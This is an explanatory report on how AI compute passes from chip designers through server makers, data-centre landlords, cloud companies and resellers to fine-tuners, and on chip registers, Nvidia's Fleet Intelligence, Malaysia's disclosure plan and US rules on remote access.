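# Tracing who supplies, resells and fine-tunes compute in frontier AI supply chains

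## Who handles compute between the chip maker and the final user

Compute is the computing power that organisations use to train, adapt and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable models, known as frontier models, need a great deal of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, general-purpose processors became impractical for this work because it requires many simultaneous calculations. Data centres on this scale cost so much to build that developers often rent time in them instead. A manufacturer, a server maker, a landlord, a cloud company and one or more resellers may therefore stand between the company that designs a chip and the organisation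 that uses it. Tracing compute means keeping records good enough to follow it through all of these companies.

Outsiders can see only part of the chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They found that the layers of the industry are relatively well understood but the links between particular firms are sparsely documented, and they warn that public documents omit private deals. Their search started from 36 model developers, so coverage is densest around those companies and may well miss small landlords or resellers.

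### The companies along the chain

Companies that design AI chips usually don't own factories. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips, and a foundry (a plant that makes chips to other firms' designs, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea) manufactures them. Memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron goes into the same package. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Nvidia lists these suppliers in its annual report, along with the contract manufacturers Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Counting chips at the source would involve few companies, since one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints.

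Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell build packaged chips into servers and racks, with networking, power and cooling parts. They sell to cloud companies and to organisations that run their own machines. Some sell under their own brand, while others build for another company's brand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, call this segment much harder to trace than chip making because so many components go into a rack. They report that assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. Their study traced value through the national accounts rather than looking for missing chips.

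Companies that own servers often do not own the building that houses them. They rent space, power and cooling from a colocation provider. The provider knows who the tenant is and how much electricity the tenant uses, but has no commercial need to know which chips are in the racks. The address on a shipping document may therefore belong to a company that neither owns nor uses the chips.

Cloud providers sell computing time on machines that stay in the data centre. Regulatory texts call the basic form of this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold 65 per cent of the world market, according to the figure Carpinelli and colleagues use, though that market includes ordinary web hosting and databases as well as AI. The usual unit of sale is the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. The big providers publish their hourly prices,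 but large customers negotiate contracts with a minimum spend and dedicated capacity, often on terms outsiders cannot see. Neoclouds are younger providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI compute, names CoreWeave as the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. It lists a significant minority of AI compute as "Other", with no definitive breakdown of the owners.

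Some resellers rent capacity from a cloud provider and sell it on, typically in smaller amounts or for shorter terms. They don't have to own or operate any chips. Others sell access to models instead of machines. The cloud provider records the reseller as the customer, regardless of who uses the compute.

The remaining companies handle models. When Carpinelli and colleagues described the industry in January 2026, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic bought cloud services and did not own large data centres. They charge other businesses per million tokens to use their models (a token is roughly a word) and sell subscriptions to people and firms. Less often they license a model outright, as OpenAI has to Microsoft. A hosting company runs a model, its own or someone else's, and charges for the answers. A fine-tuner takes an existing model, trains it further for some purpose, and uses or sells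 the result.

One company may play several of these roles. Google, for example, helps design its own chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which catalogues the parties to AI supply chains, treats its categories as functions that one organisation can combine. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between those who develop, set up, host and use infrastructure, and gives the example of an organisation that both hosts and uses a machine on its own premises. A register that logs only sales between companies would have no entry for a firm training a model on its own chips. For this reason, Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by labelling its use of compute as internal.

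### Hardware, computing time and models

Hardware, computing time and models all change hands along the chain, and each leaves different evidence. Hardware is a physical good that passes through customs and is in one party's possession at a time. Computing time is a service. The chip stays in its rack while the customer works from anywhere, and unused hours can't be saved for later. A model is a file of numbers, and whoever passes on a copy still has the original. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base much of their case for governing AI through compute on this contrast. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, while chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

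A law that covers one of the three can miss the others. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the leading importers of such chips, partly to serve that demand and probably also because some of the chips were diverted. BIS (2026) has since issued a rule targeting such rentals, in force from 19 November 2026.

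### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by passing very large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly correcting the weights. It takes more compute than any other part of development. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, called the base model, usually with far less data, to change how the model behaves or what it can do. Running the model, called inference, does not change the weights. A single answer takes little compute, but many copies of a model may run at once, so the total can be large.

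The unit for all three is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the Nvidia H100 as its reference chip. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Real workloads run below this peak speed, so multiplying it by hours of use gives an upper limit on the work done.

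US export controls measure a chip differently, by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because each operation combines a multiplication with an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The H100's TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting value counts, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains, and the calculation ignores any gain from skipping zeros in the data. One of the thresholds for control is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule applies above a total of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim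 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That total is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

A chip's TPP measures its capacity and doesn't depend on how many FLOP someone has run on it. An unused H100 has the same TPP as one that has run continuously for a year, so a hardware record can be complete without showing how much the chips were used.

"Fine-tuning compute" is compute spent on altering an existing model, so tracing it involves two chains. One runs from the chip to the server, the building, the cloud account and perhaps a reseller. The other runs from the base model to its altered version and then to the company that hosts it. The chains are linked during the days when a particular model is on particular chips, and the link can be traced later only if somebody records the model and the chips together. Some fine-tuners never rent chips. They send examples to the model's developer,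 which does the training on its own compute. The cloud provider then sees only the developer, and the fine-tuner's name is in the developer's files.

### A fictitious chain

This section uses eight invented companies to make the arrangement easier to follow. Any likeness to a real firm is accidental. The invented companies' chips are as fast as an H100.

| Fictitious company | Role | What it supplies, and to whom |
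|---|---|---|
| Alder | Chip designer, with the foundry it hires | 1,000 AI chips, to Birch |
| Birch | Server maker | 125 servers with eight chips each, to Dogwood |
| Cedar | Data-centre landlord | Space, power and cooling, to Dogwood |
| Dogwood | Neocloud, owner of the servers | Time on 600 chips for 90 days, to Fir; time on 400 chips for a year, to Elm |
| Elm | Reseller | Time on 64 chips for ten days, to Hazel; time on 100 chips by the month, to Gorse |
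| Fir | Model developer | A base model whose weights anyone may download |
| Gorse | Hosting company | The running of Hazel's altered model, to Hazel, billed by the token |
| Hazel | Fine-tuner | A drafting assistant, to law firms |

Hazel downloads Fir's model, fine-tunes it on the 64 chips and hands the result to Gorse. Hazel is the final user of those chips, meaning the organisation whose work runs on them. Its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is a holding company in another country that appears on none of the invoices.

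An official asking about Hazel's ten-day rental would mostly want to know who used the compute, how much, where, when and for what. Hazel and its parent used 64 chips for 240 hours each, or 15,360 chip-hours and at most 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The chips were in Cedar's building, and the two companies used them on the dates of the rental to fine-tune Fir's model. Someone knows each of these facts, but the knowledge is scattered. Dogwood knows its customer as Elm, Elm has no business reason to ask about the model, and Fir cannot tell what happened to a download. Gorse has the altered model but no record of where it was altered. Hazel knows the most, though it may never have heard of Cedar.

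### Who wants the answers, and who may see them

Export-control officials care most about who uses compute and where. Their rules assume that someone can check the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from obtaining equivalent compute through the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Safety regulators care more about how much compute is used and for what, because a very large training run may produce a model with dangerous capabilities wherever it takes place. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cloud providers could probably use billing information and basic technical data to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the compute consumed. Providers would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such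 as what data the model was trained on.

Customers have narrower concerns. A law firm that sends documents to Hazel's assistant may want to know which companies' machines handle them, and what happens to the service if Elm goes out of business. Researchers want totals, which they currently have to infer. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosures to investors and analysts' estimates, which attribute around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue in 2023–2025 to five large companies. It then uses the five companies' capital spending to help divide that half among them. A total with no customer names would satisfy most researchers but be nearly useless to an export-control official. The public has an interest in how few companies control the supply, who finances whom, and who answers for harm when many firms had a part in a system.

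It matters who sees a record as well as what is in it. A company may keep a record for itself, file it with a regulator, or publish it. An authority can obtain a kept record, such as Dogwood's billing log, only through a legal demand. A filed record goes to the authority routinely, and the public may never see it. Cloud companies publish their hourly prices. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping from reporting, and would leave much of the information with the provider until there is a warrant or a suspected violation. The US rule of November 2026 includes both. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule's provision for monthly reports on some shipments. A company can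 keep, file and publish the same facts at different levels of detail. Dogwood might keep hourly logs for each customer, file the names of its largest customers and publish a yearly total.

An open standard is a published specification that anyone may use, whereas open data are records that anyone may read. A standard might specify how to record a chip model, a quantity, a date and a company's identity. Dogwood and Elm could exchange confidential records in an open format, just as a supplier can give a customer a private AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. Companies also often publish figures under their own definitions, so the figures can't be added to those of other companies. Cen and colleagues used only public documents but still needed a language model to read each one and classify the relationships in it, because press releases and news reports have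 no common fields for who supplied what to whom.

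## Recording where AI chips go

A chip register lists the owner of each AI chip and, ideally, its location. Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggested an international register to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could use it to find diverted chips and decide who is liable. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a larger scheme for checking whether anyone has trained a model in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an organisation's chips, which works only if they know about all of them.

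### From manufacture to scrapping

In the fictitious chain, Alder designs a chip, Birch builds it into a server, and Dogwood installs the server in Cedar's building. A full register would hold at least six kinds of entry for that chip.

| Event | Who reports it | What the entry contains | What a missing entry could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Alder and its foundry | Serial number, model, date | The chip exists but nobody has counted it |
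| First sale | Alder and Birch | Birch as the new holder | Alder still answers for the chip |
| Transfer | Birch and Dogwood | Dogwood as the new owner | Birch has lost the chip, or sold it to someone else |
| Installation | Dogwood | Cedar's address, the server's number | The chip is in storage, or went elsewhere |
| Inspection | The inspector | Date, and whether the serial number matched | Nobody has confirmed the owner's account |
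| Scrapping | Dogwood and a recycler | Date and proof of destruction | The chip may still be in use |

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, the generation needed for efficient training chips. Monitors could film the key machines continuously, as they do in nuclear fuel production, and governments could spot new plants by tracking sales of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Cutting and packaging the finished wafers is harder to monitor because more companies do it. Shavit proposes moving wafers by secure, verifiable transport and making the most recent holder responsible for any that disappear. Sastry and colleagues also consider "ghost chips", which a plant makes but never registers. They think ghost chips are unlikely among advanced chips,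 and suggest that monitors could look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials.

The serial number has to be hard to remove or copy. Anyone can engrave the same number on a second chip, so a better identifier is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The chip signs a message with the key, and an inspector can check the signature without learning the key. Sastry and colleagues mention another option, the physically unclonable function, which works like a fingerprint for each chip. How to mark chips cheaply without damaging them was still an open question when they wrote.

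The buyer and seller both need to confirm a sale. If only the seller had to confirm it, a company that had smuggled its chips could name a buyer that never received them. Resellers can't unpack and power up every chip to prove that they have it, so the register would depend on their paperwork until a data centre switches the chip on. The register would also need to record each buyer's ultimate parent company, or a shell company could appear to be a respectable owner.

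A chip that has been sold may not be in use. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026 because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A register that recorded sales but not installations would count all of them as computing power available to their buyers.

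Some hardware would stay outside any register. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments might be unable to locate. Shavit's scheme would also exempt consumer graphics cards and the small share of data-centre chips that individuals buy. Exempting consumer cards protects people's privacy, but the gap it leaves in the register has grown. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for chips they could not get.

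### How many chips an inspector must see

An inspector picks serial numbers from the register and asks the owner to produce those chips. Matching serial numbers show that the owner still has the chips and hasn't resold them. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

Suppose the register lists 1,000 chips under Dogwood's name, and Dogwood has secretly sold 50 of them. An inspector who asks to see 45 chips chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. Smaller diversions take many more checks to detect. If Dogwood has sold only five chips, the inspector must ask to see about 370 to have the same chance.

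Shavit's own problem needs many more checks, because a forbidden training run might occupy a tiny share of the world's chips. If the monitoring period is as long as the run, the number of checks is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × r)

where p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of chips in the run, and r is the chance that such a chip has kept a trace of it. Shavit assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 30 days would take up roughly 1,300 of them. With r at 0.95, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 19,000 checks a month, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate depends on the chips' built-in software saving traces of what they train, and many chips already in use lack the security features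 for that.

Owners may also try to deceive inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors described a scheme in which an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. About $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025, shipped through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in unmarked boxes. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the prosecutors also allege that the participants used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court had found the defendants guilty when Exame reported the case. Checking a signature from every chip would expose replicas that a simple count of machines would miss, as long as the replicas had no genuine chips inside.

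### Who would hold the register

No single government can monitor the whole supply chain, so Shavit proposes that a consortium of governments keep the directory on behalf of the others, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects for its members. An independent non-profit could do the job instead. Either body would have to decide who can search the directory. It could show each state only the chips on its own territory, show all member states everything, give approved researchers access, or publish the whole list. Publishing the list would let outsiders catch errors, but it would also let every cloud company see how many chips its rivals own.

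Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse such a list, and want an answer before anyone builds it. They also point out that governments already track many private transactions. US businesses, for instance, must report cash receipts above $10,000.

Companies would need a reason to keep their entries current. A law could impose fines on those that don't. A refundable deposit might work with simpler legal arrangements. Alder would pay the deposit on each new chip, and the register's operator would return it in yearly instalments to whoever was the recorded owner. Dogwood would then insist on being recorded as the owner when it bought the chip, and an unclaimed instalment would suggest that a chip had gone missing.

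### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system already does part of this work for the company's own chips. It began as a maintenance tool, which Nvidia first described as an opt-in service that customers install themselves to monitor the use, configuration and errors of their GPUs. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge (Nvidia, 2026).

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's documentation for the agent (2026), the readings include power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory, errors, and the state of drivers and network links. The agent only reads data and can't change the server's configuration. Its code is public, so operators can check what it sends.

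An integrity check runs daily or on demand. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the result with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the result came from a genuine, unaltered Nvidia chip, which is close to what a register needs from an identifier. But Nvidia supports the check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, get only the monitoring.

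Evidence of location is weaker because it relies on the operator's own statement. According to *Inventory*, part of Nvidia's documentation for the product, the dashboard lists servers under a "compute zone", a location label that the operator supplies through the agent. If the operator supplies none, the dashboard shows "Unassigned".

Nvidia can also estimate a chip's position from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying Reuters, says this is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within two milliseconds can therefore be at most about 200 kilometres away, since the message has to go there and back. A slow answer is less informative, because the chip may be distant or the line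 may be congested. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Cedar's building or a warehouse across town.

Participation was voluntary at first, but by early November 2026 Nvidia required enrolment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings its endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays Bloomberg, adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all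 neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the stated purpose is to combat smuggling and diversion.

Reports of the announcement differ on whether Nvidia or its customers will use the tool to verify chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by BIS, and Nvidia will also make its own site visits after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* describes the tool as a way for customers to prove their chips' identity and location to BIS. In that case, customers who control the evidence can choose what to show. Nvidia has not given a start date or disclosed any penalty for refusing.

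Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Tencent alone has arranged to lease about that many from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Smugglers have no reason to install the agent, so the most useful signal may be a missing report from a chip that Nvidia's sales records list with a neocloud. Reports can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as storage, repair or a blocked connection, so someone would still have to check in person.

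### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026. The government also wants to know each centre's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it. The Vanguard USA, relaying the national news agency Bernama, reports that 55 of the 117 data-centre projects that Malaysia has approved are operating. The other 62 could report from the day they open if the law is in force by then.

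Johari said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A count of imports would not reveal this, because it doesn't change when chips leave. Officials would have to subtract declared exports and then check that the remaining chips were still on site. Malaysia regulates exports of these chips, and it added requirements for high-performance chips of US origin in July 2026, but smugglers are unlikely to declare their exports. The minister did not say whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector who finds 500 chips can't tell whether they are the same 500 that were imported.

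Johari told reporters that the duty to declare GPUs will apply only to those under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). This saves operators a lot of paperwork, but it makes Malaysia's records depend on a list that the US government can change. The Digital Ministry expects to submit its Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves.

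The trade ministry had no details yet about operators' customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most were under confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. He thought a secure, confidential reporting channel should come first.

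### Why electricity cannot give a chip count

Electricity is easy to meter, so it is tempting to work backwards from it:

number of chips = power going to AI servers / average power per chip

The average has to include each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Johari gave the example of a data centre that books 100 megawatts and uses 50. Suppose its only AI cards are Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which draws up to 600 watts according to Tom's Hardware, and everything else adds 400 watts per card, for a total of one kilowatt. If AI servers use all 50 megawatts and every card is fully busy, the site has 50,000 cards. If half the power goes to ordinary web servers, it has 25,000. If AI servers use all the power but light work halves the average draw, it has 100,000.

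The same meter reading therefore fits any number of cards from 25,000 to 100,000, even if an official knows which card is in the racks. Usually the official doesn't know, and a meter can't distinguish power drawn by the RTX Pro 5500, a card designed to comply with US export rules for China, from power drawn by a banned chip. Small diversions are also hard to detect. If someone removed 500 of 50,000 busy cards, the load would fall by one per cent, which could also happen when demand dips for an afternoon. Chips in storage use no power, so a meter can't detect them.

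Electricity data can still contradict a claim. A site that draws five megawatts can't be running 50,000 of these cards at full power, so an operator that had imported that many would have to account for them. According to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware takes much the same view, that power data may expose discrepancies between imports and operations but a count from power alone is "virtually impossible".

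### The customer who never touches the chip

If the fictitious chain had a perfect register, the entries for the 64 chips would not change during the ten days when Hazel fine-tunes its model. They would list Dogwood as the owner, Cedar's building as the location and a recent inspection with no problems. The entries would be the same if a company barred from buying such chips had rented them for the week.

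This gap affects a large part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips, so a list of owners would mostly name cloud companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for organisations that cannot import the chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. Every one of those chips could be where its owner said it was. Nvidia's chief executive has said that his company counted every GPU at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for suspected diversion, but a count doesn't show who was using them.

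US law on such rentals was still unsettled in November 2026. Shortly before the new BIS rule took effect, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to overseas cloud access, but the Senate had not.

A register could include rentals, but they could require many more entries than ownership. An ownership entry may stay correct for years, whereas Dogwood could in principle rent each of its 1,000 chips to a new customer every hour, producing 24,000 entries a day. Software could file these entries automatically, or the register could cover only large or long rentals. Even so, the entry for Hazel's 64 chips would list Elm rather than Hazel.

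## How resale hides who uses the compute

In the fictitious chain, Dogwood's files list Elm instead of Hazel because Elm pays Dogwood. Each company keeps the records it needs to deliver a service and send an invoice, and those records usually cover only its direct customer. Hazel's name can therefore be missing even if no company hides anything.

### Why companies resell compute

A neocloud has to pay for its servers long before they earn back their cost, and its lenders want to see committed income. When Elm rents 400 chips for a year, Dogwood can show the contract to a bank, and Elm takes on the risk of finding customers. If Elm pays $2 per chip-hour and charges $3, it must sell two-thirds of its roughly 3.5 million chip-hours to cover the rent. Hazel needed only 64 chips for ten days, so it could not have offered Dogwood a contract like that.

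Some resale is unplanned. A developer that leased chips for a long training run may finish early or drop the project, then sublet the remaining months to recover part of the cost. Distributors and regional cloud companies also handle tasks that a chip designer may not want to take on in every country, such as invoicing in the local currency, stocking spare parts and answering calls in the customer's language. Nvidia does not sell most of its data-centre GPUs directly to the companies that use them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, it relies on distributors, server builders, cloud providers and regional partners. Selling this way is efficient in an ordinary market, but it complicates export rules that depend on who finally uses the chips.

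### What each seller knows

The company that rents space in a colocation data centre may not be the one using the compute. DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, has Oracle among its five largest customers, according to a person familiar with the company quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Oracle is a cloud company that leases chips to others, so its name on a tenancy agreement doesn't show whose work runs in the building. The same person said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of DayOne's booked capacity and used it for general-purpose processors rather than AI. Other sources told the newspaper that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres. These figures all come from unnamed people, and outsiders have no tenancy records to check them against.

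In a wholesale lease, one cloud company rents a block of chips to another, often for a year or more. The owner can see how much power the chips draw and how busy they are. But the lessee sets up its own customers' accounts, so their names are in the lessee's files.

Servers may pass through several sellers before anyone switches them on. In late 2024 Nvidia reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and check that those customers still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Nvidia presumably went through the server makers because they held the customer lists. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia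 between 2023 and 2025. It considers this an undercount because it could include only chips named in the available documents.

Access to a hosted model is even easier to resell, because the reseller needs no equipment and delivers only text. Suppose another invented company, Ivy, buys access to Hazel's drafting assistant and sells it to law firms. A law firm's request goes from Ivy to Hazel and then to Gorse, whose rented chips produce the answer. The request might mention the law firm, but the account belongs to Hazel, and Gorse's contract may forbid it to read or keep what customers write.

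The table below lists what each company learns from ordinary business, when no law or contract requires it to ask for more. The table also includes Juniper, an invented distributor that buys servers from Birch and sells them to Dogwood.

| Arrangement | Seller | What the seller knows about its customer | Where its knowledge of the final user stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Cedar, the landlord | Dogwood's name, floor space and electricity use | At Dogwood. Cedar needs no list of chips or of Dogwood's customers |
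| Wholesale lease | Dogwood, the owner of the servers | Elm's name, the chips it leases and how busy they are | At Elm |
| Wholesale lease, next tier | Elm, the reseller | Hazel's name, payment details and hours of use | At Hazel. Elm has found the final user, but not its parent company or what it is training |
| Resale through a distributor | Alder, the chip designer | Birch's name and the number of chips it orders | At Birch, unless Birch reports its own sales |
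| Resale through a distributor, next tier | Birch, the server maker | Juniper's name and the serial numbers it received | At Juniper |
| Resale through a distributor, last tier | Juniper, the distributor | Dogwood's name and delivery address | At Dogwood. Juniper may hear no more unless something breaks |
| Resale of model access | Gorse, the hosting company | Hazel's account and the number of tokens | At Hazel |
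| Resale of model access, next tier | Hazel, the model's owner | Ivy's account and its total use | At Ivy |
| Resale of model access, last tier | Ivy, the reseller | The law firm's name and its use | At the law firm, which is the final user |

The smallest company, at the bottom of the chain, usually has the best records of who the final user is. An investigator who starts with the chip designer has to get records from each tier in turn, and the search can end if one company has closed, lost its files or refuses to answer.

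Sellers know more about who will use the compute when the buyer is purchasing it for a particular customer. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of one such deal. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat paid the server maker Aivres about $100 million for 32 racks. Aivres knew the intended user before the sale because it had helped Indosat sign up INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, as a client. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with US export rules at the time. PC Gamer also states that the racks went to China, but this is probably a misreading, because shipping those chips to China requires a US licence and Indosat's chief executive defended the deal as one with a foreign customer.

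### Leases to Chinese companies before November 2026

INF Tech was a small customer for this market. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent's arrangement with Oracle covered 100,000 GPUs, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar long-term leases. Most of the data centres involved run chips such as Nvidia's B300, which US rules bar from sale to China. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, leases compute in China and abroad. Companies like these were the largest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Financial Times.

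US export rules did not yet cover such rentals, so a reseller was not evading them merely by serving Chinese customers. Some sellers evidently knew that their customers were Chinese. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would, because of the risk of a future ban.

Nvidia reportedly put its own limit on the trade before the government did. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners around the world, by word of mouth, that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. The limit applied only to new deals, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Resale makes compliance with such a quota hard to measure. If Dogwood leased 600 of its 1,000 chips to Elm, and Elm counted as a Singaporean company, Dogwood would report none of those 600 chips as leased to a Chinese customer.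 If all of Elm's customers were Chinese, the Chinese share of Dogwood's chips would be at least 60 per cent. A quota needs a rule on whether to count the buyer, the buyer's parent or the final user, and Nvidia's spoken instructions may not have included one.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule is based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Leases that were routine in October may now affect whether a data centre can get more chips. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

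### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case of uncertainty about who used a large number of chips, though the case is disputed. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters explainer, reports that it is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company incorporated in October 2023. A reporter who went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports that Megaspeed has seven subsidiaries in five countries. Of these, Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, appears most often in accounts of the company's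 hardware and finances.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. C4ADS estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The New York Times used trade records to estimate that Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company imported at least $4.8 billion of it between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. The two estimates overlap and can't be added together. Most of the first $2 billion or so of hardware came through the US branch of a Chinese company rather than straight from Nvidia, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

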